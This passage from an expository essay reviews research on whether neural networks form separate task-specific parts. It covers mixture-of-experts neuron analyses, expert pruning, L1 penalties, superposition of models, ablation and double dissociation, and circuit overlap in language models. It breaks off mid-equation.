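The neurons within an expert need not all serve the same domains. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured individual neurons in six models, using nine groups of text. These covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, mostly in both multiple-choice and free-writing form. They measured a neuron's importance by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the weight the router gave its expert.

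Zhou and colleagues compared the most important 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of text from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. For an average domain, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons that were important for that domain alone.

The router tended to send a domain's tokens to the experts that were rich in that domain's neurons. These experts received a share of tokens that was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for their own domain than for others, depending on the model. So an expert can serve several domains and still be used more for some of them, which could explain why some researchers find domain experts and others don't.

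The top neurons depended on a task's form as well as its subject. Averaged over several cut-offs, multiple-choice and free-writing texts on the same subject shared only 35% of their top neurons, while two samples in the same form shared 61–67%. A researcher who finds different neurons for mathematics and medicine therefore has to check that both sets of questions had the same form.

With nine broad groups of text, this method can't detect a narrow operation that many subjects need, such as closing brackets. But it can detect changes that counts of expert use would miss. During OLMoE's pretraining, the ranking of experts by importance changed less from one saved version to the next than the ranking of neurons did, so the network's use of its experts could look settled while their contents were still changing. The correlation between the neuron rankings in the first and last versions was only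 0.34.

### Networks with deliberate specialists

Nandakumar and colleagues proved that a one-layer network can have one expert per task for simple factual tasks, although ordinary training doesn't require this. In their model, a task consists of sentence patterns, such as "X is in Y", and a table of facts, which might pair Paris with France. One attention head identifies the pattern and another identifies the subject. The router uses only the pattern to send the token to that task's expert, which looks up the answer.

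An expert needs at most L × T + N neurons, where L is the maximum length of a pattern, T is the number of patterns for the task and N is the maximum number of facts. For 200 facts and five patterns of up to ten words each, 250 neurons are enough. The same paper proves that a dense network can also separate its tasks, using the same kind of negative bias as the switching layer in the first section.

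Nandakumar and colleagues then trained one-layer networks on up to 50 such tasks. With the ordinary loss, with or without load balancing, the router spread each task over several experts. They then added a penalty for sending a token to any expert other than the one assigned to its task. In an example with 20 tasks and seven experts, each task went mostly to one expert. Accuracy was similar with all three methods in most settings, so the answers alone would not have shown which network had task experts.

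This method needs a task label for every token, but the document pools in *EMO*, which let a network do well on one subject with a quarter of its experts, do not. They rely on the tokens of a document usually belonging to the same domain, and training determines what each pool is for.

Another approach is to train the specialists separately. Branch-Train-Merge, from 2022, trains copies of one language model, each on different data, so the specialists are complete models that share only their early training. To answer a request, the system averages their predictions, giving more weight to the copies that best predict the request's own text.

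*FlexOlmo* describes a way to put such specialists inside one network. The developers first train a dense model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each data owner then adds a second expert next to the original feed-forward network in every layer, and trains only the new experts and their part of the router. Because all the owners train their experts alongside the same fixed feed-forward networks and attention layers, the developers can then combine the experts without joint training.

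They compared several ways of using specialists in mathematics, code and educational text alongside the public model.

| System | Average over all tests | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 42.5 | 50.4 |
| External router, with Llama as the classifier | 40.0 | 21.5 |
| External router, with OLMo as the classifier | 40.8 | 41.5 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 |
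| Separately trained experts in one network | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same training compute | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the compute | 51.5 | 53.4 |

The external routers lost much of the mathematics specialist's ability because they sometimes chose the wrong model, while the combined network kept all of it. When the developers trained the experts without the fixed partner, the combined network's average fell to 38.8, barely above the public model's.

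In a larger version with eight experts, four of them active at a time, text tended to go to the expert for its domain. The public expert was also active much of the time, and the combination of active experts changed from layer to layer. When the developers removed the news expert, the network got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. These experts are specialists, but they work best in a network that combines them and has components they all share.

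### Deleting experts

Routing records show where tokens go, but finding out which experts a task needs requires deleting some and testing the model. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, used both methods on DeepSeek-R1. For each of three domains (mathematics, science and programming), they listed the 128 experts per layer with the most routing weight. They then removed the experts that were on only one list and tested the model on all three domains.

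| Experts removed | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Those listed only for mathematics | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Those listed only for science | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Those listed only for programming | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Removing the experts for one domain always harmed performance in that domain most, which is the double dissociation expected from separate parts. The other two columns act as a control. But the harm was limited. Without its mathematics-only experts, the model still scored 67.3 on a difficult competition, so most of its mathematical ability came from other experts and the always-on parts.

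Dong and colleagues also tried to keep as few experts as possible. From 25 example problems in a domain, they estimated how much each expert changed the tokens' vectors, and kept the 128 experts per layer with the largest effects. With a separate selection for each domain, the reduced model averaged 66.6 over eight tests, compared with 67.2 for the full model. Keeping a random half of the experts gave a score of 17.4, and keeping the half that the router had used most often gave only 31.6. How often the router picks an expert is evidently a poor guide to how much the expert matters.

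With only 64 experts per layer, the average score dropped to 45.2, but the size of the drop varied greatly by domain. The score on one mathematics test fell only from 77.1 to 72.8, while the score on a medical exam fell from 92.7 to 26.6.

When the researchers chose a single half of DeepSeek-R1's experts for all the domains together, the model still averaged 61.5, or 91% of its full score. Much of what they deleted was therefore unnecessary for any of the tests, or other experts could replace it. So even if a domain survives the loss of half the experts, that doesn't show that it has its own half, separate from the other domains.

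The choice of what to keep can still decide whether an ability survives. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the expert neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they chose which neurons to keep for eleven domains at once, the model scored 4.0 on one programming test. When they chose for five domains in which the model writes free-form answers, it scored 66.8. The network had the same size and architecture in both cases.

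Deleting an expert can show that it takes part in a task, but not that it does nothing else. Lasy and colleagues give the example of an expert that is often active on Spanish text. Removing it might harm the model's Spanish even if Spanish is only a small part of what the expert does. To show that the expert handles only Spanish, a researcher would have to test everything else the model can do.

### What a router in the diagram tells an observer

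A router in the diagram means that the network can send different tasks to different experts. Whether it does so depends largely on the training objective, which the diagram doesn't show.

The number of experts is also a poor guide to the number of specialists, because one expert can handle several unrelated tasks and one domain can depend on neurons in many experts. Testing whether mathematics and programming are separate in a particular network requires deleting the experts used for each, measuring the effect on both, and comparing the results with those from deleting the same number of random experts. The always-on parts need testing too, because two tasks with entirely different experts could still depend on the same attention layers.

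## Controlled experiments: when separate parts form without a router

A dense network has no router whose choices researchers can record, so they have to find its parts, if it has any, by experiment. This is easiest in small networks trained from scratch, because the experimenter knows every task, can train dozens of copies, and can change one condition at a time. Two networks with the same architecture diagram and parameter count often end up organised differently even when they learn the same tasks, so those two properties alone don't determine a network's organisation.

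### Learning addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for parts at the level of single weights. They trained a network on all its tasks and froze its weights. Then they trained a mask, which has an on-off switch for each weight, on only one of the tasks. Each switch began with a 90% chance of being on, and a penalty on weights that stayed on pushed training to turn off those the task didn't need. The remaining weights form a part of the network that can do the task on its own. A switch can only keep or delete a weight, not adjust its value, which limits what the mask can learn, although choosing which weights to delete is still a mild form of training.

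They tested for two properties, specialisation and reuse. A network specialises if it uses different weights for very different functions. It reuses weights if it uses the same ones for the same function wherever that function is needed.

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified the operation. The masks, which mark the weights each operation needs, overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between, so the networks specialised to some extent. Part of the difference is that multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of an ordinary feed-forward network, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. A recurrent network, which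 feeds its neurons' outputs back as inputs at the next time step, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

To test reuse, they gave a network four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had it compute a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own input and output neurons. One adder in the middle of the network could have served both pairs, but the feed-forward network learned a separate adder for each.

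| Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% |
| Only those in the mask for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those | 92% | 21% |

Guessing among 100 possible answers is right 1% of the time. Recurrent networks separated the two sums even more cleanly, including when the pairs arrived one after the other and a single adder could have handled both in turn.

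Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the tasks are. To use one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network has to learn to bring them to the same place, using the same kind of weights that do the arithmetic. Learning a second adder is evidently easier if there is room for one. Tasks did share weights when room ran short. In a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, the output layer had the fewest weights and filled up first, so later tasks had to share weights there.

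So two tasks that look identical to a person may share nothing inside a network. Gato's tasks all enter and leave as tokens through the same layers, which by this account should favour sharing, at least near the input and output.

### A penalty on connections

The network in Shi and colleagues' main experiment has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons. It takes two numbers, a and b, each written as seven binary digits, and computes a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), with separate output neurons for each result. Because it computes all five for every input, it never has to select a task or switch between parts. The researchers trained 30 copies of the network in each condition and varied the strength of an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of the weights to the training loss.

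They then measured how much each of the five results depended on each weight. Let pᵣ be the fraction of a weight's total effect that falls on task r. The weight's score is

(Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight that affects only one task scores 1, and a weight that affects all five equally scores 0. A weight that affects two tasks equally scores (1/2 − 1/5)/(4/5) = 0.375. A layer's modularity score is the average over its weights, with influential weights counting for more. The calculation uses only the top quarter of the weights for each task.

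Without a penalty, the median score for the deepest block of hidden-layer weights was 0.277 at the end of training. With a penalty of strength 5 it was 0.883, and doubling the penalty didn't raise it further. Much of this separation developed after the first fifth of training, when the score was 0.516. The first block stayed comparatively unspecialised throughout.

This pattern fits the finding about inputs and outputs. All five calculations start from the same two numbers but use different output neurons, and the network separates them towards the end. A network that answers every task through the same output neurons might not show it.

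This network's layer sizes give it about 195,000 weights at every penalty strength, so its architecture and parameter count can't show whether it scores 0.28 or 0.88. The number of nonzero weights does change, because the penalty drives many to zero, but a published parameter count normally includes those too.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the parts worked alone. For each calculation, they kept the most important weights, up to a quarter of each matrix, and set the rest to zero. Without a penalty, even keeping a quarter of the weights only partly preserved the calculation. With a penalty of strength 5, a much smaller set of weights was nearly as accurate as the whole network on the calculation it was chosen for, and less accurate on the others.

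The researchers could also combine the parts to compute a(a + b). In one route, they passed the result of the addition part, together with a, to the multiplication part. In the other, they computed a² and ab separately and added them. At the two strongest penalties shown, both routes did at least as well as the full network. But the researchers chose the order of the steps and rounded each result to binary digits before feeding it back in, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would connect its parts this way by itself.

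The kind of penalty matters as well as its strength. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, left larger and less specialised parts than an L1 penalty did. This is probably because an L2 penalty pushes less on a weight as it shrinks, so useless connections become small without disappearing, while an L1 penalty pushes with the same force until they reach zero.

In another test, Shi and colleagues weighted errors on one calculation five times as heavily as errors on the others. Emphasising ab or a(a + b) improved all five calculations on average. Emphasising a² or b² improved that calculation but worsened the others, and emphasising a + b worsened all five. The networks in which all five improved also had more clearly separated parts than those in which only the emphasised calculation improved. Improvement across tasks is therefore not a reliable sign that they use mostly the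 same parts of a network, at least when its first layer serves them all.

An L1 penalty doesn't produce every kind of module. *Growing Brains* (2023) describes recurrent networks trained on 20 cognitive tasks, in which each neuron has a position in space. An L1 penalty alone didn't gather neurons with the same function into one region, but a penalty that increased with the length of each connection did.

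### Neurons and directions

Changing the activation function can hide separate parts from a researcher who looks only at neurons. In the experiment described earlier, Saha and colleagues used recurrent networks with 256 neurons and an input that indicated the task. Some used softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Both kinds exceeded 95% accuracy on every task.

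For each neuron, the researchers calculated the variance of its activity across trials of task A and across trials of task B, and compared the two:

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B).

The result is 1 for a neuron that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. A neuron counted as specialised if its result was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means it varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. The softplus and tanh networks had the same size, wiring and tasks. For the two unrelated tasks (responding in the opposite direction and reporting the stronger stimulus), 74% of neurons were specialised in the softplus networks and 30% in the tanh networks.

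Ablation gave an even larger difference. The double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones. If removing A's part lowers accuracy by 60 points on A and 5 on B, while removing B's part lowers it by 50 on B and 10 on A, the score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Removing specialised neurons gave 0.59 with softplus, compared with the 0.00 reported earlier for tanh. Removing directions instead of neurons raised the tanh score to 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles, and to 0.47 when they didn't.

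Two neurons are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose task A depends on a signal a and task B on a signal b. If neuron 1 holds a and neuron 2 holds b, each neuron is a specialist. A rotation mixes them:

n₁ = 0.8a − 0.6b

n₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b

The next layer can recover both signals exactly with different weights and no extra parameters, since a = 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ and b = −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂. If the relevant signal is 10 in each task and the other is zero, ablation has these effects.

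| Removed | Signal left in task A | Signal left in task B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Neuron 1 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Neuron 2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| The direction 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ | 0 | 10 |
| The direction −0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂ | 10 | 0 |

Removing either neuron harms both tasks, as it would if they shared machinery. Removing a direction harms only one.

The example also suggests why the activation function matters. In task B, n₁ is −6. ReLU would turn that into zero, and the next layer would compute b as 6.4 and a as 4.8, even though signal a is absent. Tanh lets small positive and negative values through almost unchanged, so a network can mix its signals freely.

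This can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers who introduced the variance measure in 2019 had trained 256 networks with various settings on 20 tasks. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU activation functions formed more than five clusters of neurons, each active in its own subset of the tasks. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that removes negative values, formed only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. L1 penalties made much less difference than the activation function.

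A search through all possible directions might find separation even where there is none. Saha and colleagues tested this on ten other tanh networks, which had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The directions they found gave an average score of 0.261, compared with 0.010 for directions fitted to shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random directions of the same flexibility. The method also found little or no separation, as it should, between two tasks that are largely the same, reporting the stronger of two stimuli and doing so after a delay. The best score for that pair was 0.05 with softplus and zero with tanh.

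The motion and colour networks also show that activations can be misleading without ablation. The researchers found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion. It predicted this well, but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same caution applies to the activation plots for Gato and π0.5.

The parts that form in such networks may correspond to operations that several tasks share, rather than to whole tasks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024) reports that networks reused patterns of activity across tasks. For example, all tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states, with each position on the ring standing for one direction. When the activation function allowed only positive values, each such operation had its own cluster of neurons, and removing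 a cluster hurt performance on the tasks that needed its operation. The double-addition networks lacked this reuse. The difference may arise because tasks in experiments of this kind usually share inputs and outputs.

### More tasks than a network has room for

If size predicted organisation, training a small network on many tasks should have a consistent effect. Wu and Gu tested this in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), using recurrent layers of 64, 32, 25 and 16 neurons and different numbers of tasks from a set of 20. They measured modularity from the weights alone. Their method sorts the neurons into groups, then compares the strength of the connections within groups with the strength expected if the same connections were spread at random.

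Modularity increased with the number of tasks only in the two smaller network sizes, and had no clear relation to it in the two larger ones. The smaller networks also performed worse and had fewer connections. A layer of 16 neurons has 256 connections among its neurons, compared with 4,096 for a layer of 64.

The full version of this work, *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* (2026), compares networks trained on one task, on many at once, and on many introduced step by step. Training on many tasks produced more modular networks than training on one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Introducing the tasks step by step produced the most modular networks. Shi and colleagues also report that a network that keeps the learned wiring pattern but restarts from random weights can learn better, particularly when capacity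 is short.

Even if a shortage of neurons makes a network more modular, its modules may not specialise in different tasks, so this result can fit with the argument that a small network is more likely to share. Wu and Gu measured the modularity of the wiring, which doesn't show which tasks use each group of neurons. A network could have five tightly connected groups and use all five for every task. Wu and Gu suggest that modular wiring may let a network reuse its limited circuits efficiently, which would be a form of sharing. Researchers would have to ablate each group and test every task to tell whether the groups are specialists or reused components.

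*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* reports that built-in modules tend to specialise when resources are very tight, but only if the features of the environment are separable. How specialised the modules are also changes over time, depending on when and how much information passes between them.

The order of training has no simple effect either. Step-by-step learning gave the most modular wiring in the 2026 experiments, but Flesch and colleagues found task-selective neurons only when they mixed their two tasks. The results are hard to compare because one concerns connections and the other neuron activity.

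The way a network gets its connections also affects how modular it becomes. Wu and Gu trained networks of 84 neurons that all ended with 800 connections. Some had all 800 from the beginning, while others started with none and gained ten every 500 training batches. The networks that grew were more modular under all three rules for placing connections.

The size of the initial random weights matters too. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares a recurrent network that has built-in modules with one that doesn't. The size of the initial weights determined how many dimensions the networks' activity occupied. The two networks arranged their tasks in much the same way when their activity occupied many dimensions. With few dimensions, the modular network represented similar tasks in overlapping directions and separated dissimilar ones, while the other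 network did so only weakly.

### Fifty models in one set of weights

Many complete models can occupy the same weights without sharing any function. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, did this by giving each task a key, in the simplest case a random list of plus and minus signs. The network multiplies the inputs of every layer by the current task's signs before applying its weights. With c for the list of signs, a layer computes

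y = W(c ⊙ x),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose the input is a four-pixel image in which the first two pixels are always equal, and so are the last two. Model 1 has the weights (3, 3, 1, 1) and the key (1, 1, 1, 1). Model 2 has the weights (2, 2, 5, 5) and the key (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying each model's weights by its key, entry by entry, and adding the results gives a single stored list, (5, 1, 6, −4).

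For the image (1, 1, 2, 2), the four stored weights reproduce the outputs of two models with four weights each. The first key leaves the image unchanged, and the stored weights give 5 + 1 + 12 − 8 = 10. Model 1 alone would give the same result, 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. The second key turns the image into (1, −1, 2, −2), and the stored weights give 5 − 1 + 12 + 8 = 24, as Model 2 alone would.

The counting argument still holds because neither model needed all four weights. With paired pixels, only the sum of the weights in each pair affects the answer, so each model contains just two useful numbers, and four weights can hold both models. Cheung and colleagues make the same assumption about real images, whose pixels are far from independent. With more models, the separation is only approximate, and the other models add some noise.

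They tested the method by training a network on 50 digit-recognition tasks in sequence, each with its own shuffling of the pixels. After all 50, an ordinary network averaged 61.8% accuracy on the last ten tasks, while one with a key for each task averaged 97.6%. In a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, accuracy on the first task hardly changed after training on the other 49.

That network has about 5.8 million weights, or 116,000 per task, which is more than enough to recognise handwritten digits. Each key adds 4,880 signs. In another version, a new task needs only one extra number per layer, and the average was still 97.2%. An observer who assumed that each specialist must be at least as large as the full network would calculate that 50 specialists need 291 million parameters, and would wrongly conclude that the tasks must share machinery.

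Every weight in this network contributes to all 50 tasks, so deleting weights at random would harm all of them. But the weights do a different job in each task. The network holds a collection of specialist models in one shared set of weights, and the keys keep them separate, as a router would. Someone has to supply the right key, because Cheung and colleagues did not solve the general problem of recognising the task.

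### From small networks to large ones

The negative result carries over to large models most securely. If networks with identical sizes and diagrams can differ this much, knowing a language model's size and diagram can't be enough to establish how it is organised. The specific numbers carry over much less well. A modularity score of 0.88 comes from five calculations that the researchers defined in advance, each with its own outputs. A language model answers every kind of request through the same output layer, and its text rarely has labels showing where one task ends and another begins. Shi and colleagues leave open whether their method would recover comparable parts from unlabelled tasks.

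They repeated the experiment with a very small transformer, whose token vectors had 32 entries. In 23 runs, the weights selected for each calculation again preserved that calculation better than the others did. But developers usually train large language models with weight decay, which is close to an L2 penalty, and the L2 penalty produced weaker specialisation.

The lesson about directions probably applies more widely. A transformer passes each token's vector from block to block without applying ReLU or a similar function to the vector itself, so there is less reason for each entry to have its own meaning. Saha and colleagues found evidence of this in Swin-Base, a transformer for images. They tried to separate what a picture shows from its artistic style, then searched for similar pictures using each half of the representation. Searching with the style half turned up 1.1 times as many style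 matches as searching with the other half when the researchers could only sort neurons, 7.2 times as many when they could rotate the representation, and 16.1 times as many when they could also stretch it. With randomly assigned labels, the ratio stayed close to 1.

The same approach separated grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Those tests, like the one on images, measured which examples had similar representations. They didn't show that removing one half of the representation would damage one ability and spare the other.

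## Looking inside language models: ablation, shared circuits and decomposed weights

When developers publish a language model's weights, anyone can switch off parts of the model and see which abilities get worse. Choosing what to switch off is hard, because a large model has more than a million feed-forward neurons and nobody has a complete list of its tasks.

### Removing what one ability needs

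In a network with internal switching, removing the neurons that matter most for arithmetic should ruin arithmetic but leave grammar intact, and vice versa. In a network with sharing, removing either set should harm both abilities.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran this test on six dense models with between 24 billion and 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron, the researchers calculated

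importance = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient.

The gradient measures how much the right answer's lead over the alternative grows when the neuron's activity rises slightly. If a neuron's activity is 3 for the first problem and 1 for the second, and each extra unit of activity adds 0.2 to the lead, the neuron scores (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. To score highly, a neuron must both respond to the change in the problem and affect the answer.

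For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They then gave the model a different task and set those neurons to the values they would have had on the alternative version of the problem.

| Domain whose neurons the researchers changed | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Loss of accuracy in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
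| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The loss averaged 25.9% for pairs of tasks within a domain and 2.5% for pairs from different domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the within-domain loss would be about 19%.

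The method misses neurons that work the same way on every problem, which might be the ones that tasks share most. A neuron needed for every addition problem scores zero and stays on if its activity is the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. So does a neuron that detects that the prompt is a question. The method therefore tends to select neurons that carry the details of one answer. Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the chosen neurons to zero or to their average activity, but they still chose those neurons by the same score. They also looked only at feed-forward neurons at the last token before the answer, so they would not have seen any sharing through the attention heads.

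The form of the tasks could also exaggerate the separation. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples, and Zhou and colleagues had found in mixture-of-experts models that a task's form affects which neurons matter. As a check, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older, much weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. If vocabulary and templates alone produced the groups, GPT-2 should have shown them too. However, a stronger model may also represent a prompt's form in more detail.

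Ablation results need a comparison with random damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that performance fell by 7.88% when researchers set the top 1% of units for various grammatical rules, one rule at a time, to their average activity. Doing the same to random units lowered performance by 5.82%, so random damage could account for nearly three quarters of the drop. Setting units to zero can be even more misleading, because it may give the network values that never occur in normal use. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that removing a few outlier neurons could explain an earlier report of a "language network" inside language models. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the small losses in other domains when one domain's neurons were changed serve as a control, because the researchers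 changed the same number of neurons each time.

### Double dissociation without modules

The losses in the table form a double dissociation, the strictest of the tests for separate parts. Neuropsychologists have used double dissociations for decades and argued about how much they prove. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria gives the scores of two patients who had developed a reading disorder.

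| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

Patient CAV did better on abstract words and patient PW on concrete ones. The natural explanation is that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word, and that each patient had damage to a different system.

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that a neural network without such systems could produce the same pattern. The network took in a written word and produced its meaning, then its pronunciation. A group of "clean-up" units, connected in a loop with the units for meaning, corrected incomplete meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that these extra features let concrete words make better use of the loop, so they depended less on the direct connections from the letters.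 Damage to the direct connections therefore hurt abstract words more and damage to the loop hurt concrete words more, even though both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

Bullinaria sees this as mostly a disagreement about the word "module", since the two damaged places did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. The network was also small, with 40 words and ten units in each hidden layer. In a network that small, one unit can matter so much that it acts as a module. In Bullinaria's own simulations, apparent double dissociations of this sort disappeared as the networks grew, but another kind remained. A large network could lose common but irregular items under some damage, and rare but regular items under other damage, without having a separate part for either. The tasks language models learn also differ greatly in how common and how regular they are, so this objection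 applies to them too.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) trained ten copies of a simpler network, made ten duplicates of each, and removed random connections between letters and meanings. Most of the 100 damaged networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. A researcher who happened to study one network of each kind could report a double dissociation, even though the damage was to a single set of connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes similar results as the tails of a bell curve.

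Chance can't explain the language-model results, because Han and colleagues averaged over 2,070 task combinations and found the same pattern in all six models. Plaut's explanation, that several domains use the same neurons to different degrees, is harder to rule out. It could explain why ablating the physical-reasoning neurons reduced accuracy in the other domains by about a quarter as much as in physical reasoning itself. For the language neurons the ratio is about 1 to 44, which makes unequal use of shared neurons a much less convincing explanation.

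### How much circuits overlap

A circuit is a set of parts in a trained network that together produce one behaviour. To compare two circuits, researchers often use the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts they have in common divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 parts each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or 0.33. Scores between tasks should be high if the tasks share parts, and near zero if the network switches between separate parts for each task, leaving out the parts that read the input, recognise the task and produce the output.

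The score depends heavily on what counts as a part. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models, using two ways of ranking the parts. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic and two sets of science questions. The parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in one version of the experiment, and single neurons in the other. The table shows the results for one of the rankings.

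| | Heads and whole layers | Single neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the task's examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Overlap between the circuits of different tasks | 0.56 | Near zero, except between the two sets of science questions |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

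The tasks appear to share nearly all their heads and layers but to rely on largely different neurons. Removing the neurons that recur in one task harms that task far more than the others. Both findings can hold because a feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can need the same layer without having a neuron in common.

The neuron results also count against the idea that the model is a set of whole specialists. A specialist for addition should use much the same parts whenever it adds, but very few of the neurons that mattered in one example mattered in at least half of the others. The model seems to use a small core of neurons for each task, plus many others that change from example to example.

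Addition came closest to having dedicated parts. When Li and Subramani removed the heads and layers that belonged to addition's circuit but not to another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the remaining tasks, removing the equivalent parts harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit they belonged to. In the model Llama-3.2-3B, 14 feed-forward layers and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task.

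A low overlap can also come from the way researchers find circuits. When Li and Subramani used two rankings to find circuits for the same task, the circuits overlapped by 0.23 at the level of heads and layers, less than the 0.56 between circuits for different tasks under a single ranking. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as the same problem with different syntax. Their average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task and model. An overlap of 0.3 between two different tasks would therefore be weak evidence that they use separate parts of the model.

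In Han and colleagues' study, the overlap index for two tasks' top neurons was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. If two sets of equal size share a fraction s of their members, the index is s/(2 − s). Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared about 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains about 6%. Random sets would share 0.1%. So the domains have more in common than the contrast between 12.9% and 3.0% suggests, and even two tasks in the same domain mostly depend on different top neurons.

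*K-MSHC* (2025) reports that the strongest attention heads for grammar, arithmetic and word problems were almost entirely different in a 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family. With a looser threshold, arithmetic and word problems shared about 10% of their important heads, and arithmetic and grammar about 9%. That difference is surprisingly small, given that word problems often require arithmetic.

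The evidence for sharing is clearer across languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines whether the company's model Claude contains a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude", each answering in its own language. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

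The larger model would have shared less if networks shared machinery only when they ran out of room. The comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size, but it fits the view that a model with many parameters has room for either shared or separate machinery. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found very similar features across languages, followed by language-specific steps that produced the words. A common feature is only indirect evidence of common weights, but it does mean that later layers can process the concept with one set of weights rather than one for each language.

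### Signals that set the task

A language model can often work out a task from a few examples. Given "hot, cold; tall, short; big", it should continue with "small". To test whether a single vector can set this task, a researcher can average the model's activity at the last token over many such prompts, then add the average to its activity on a prompt with no examples. If the model now gives opposites, the added vector was enough. Researchers call this a function vector or a task vector, although "task vector" can also mean the change in a model's weights after fine-tuning.

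*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared the attention heads that represent a task under two styles of prompt. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same in both styles. Similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often had different ones.

Like the task tags that Sourbut proposed looking for in Gato, such a signal is compatible with both designs. If the signal is a vector v, and x is the rest of the layer's input, the sums in a feed-forward layer are

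W(x + v) = Wx + Wv,

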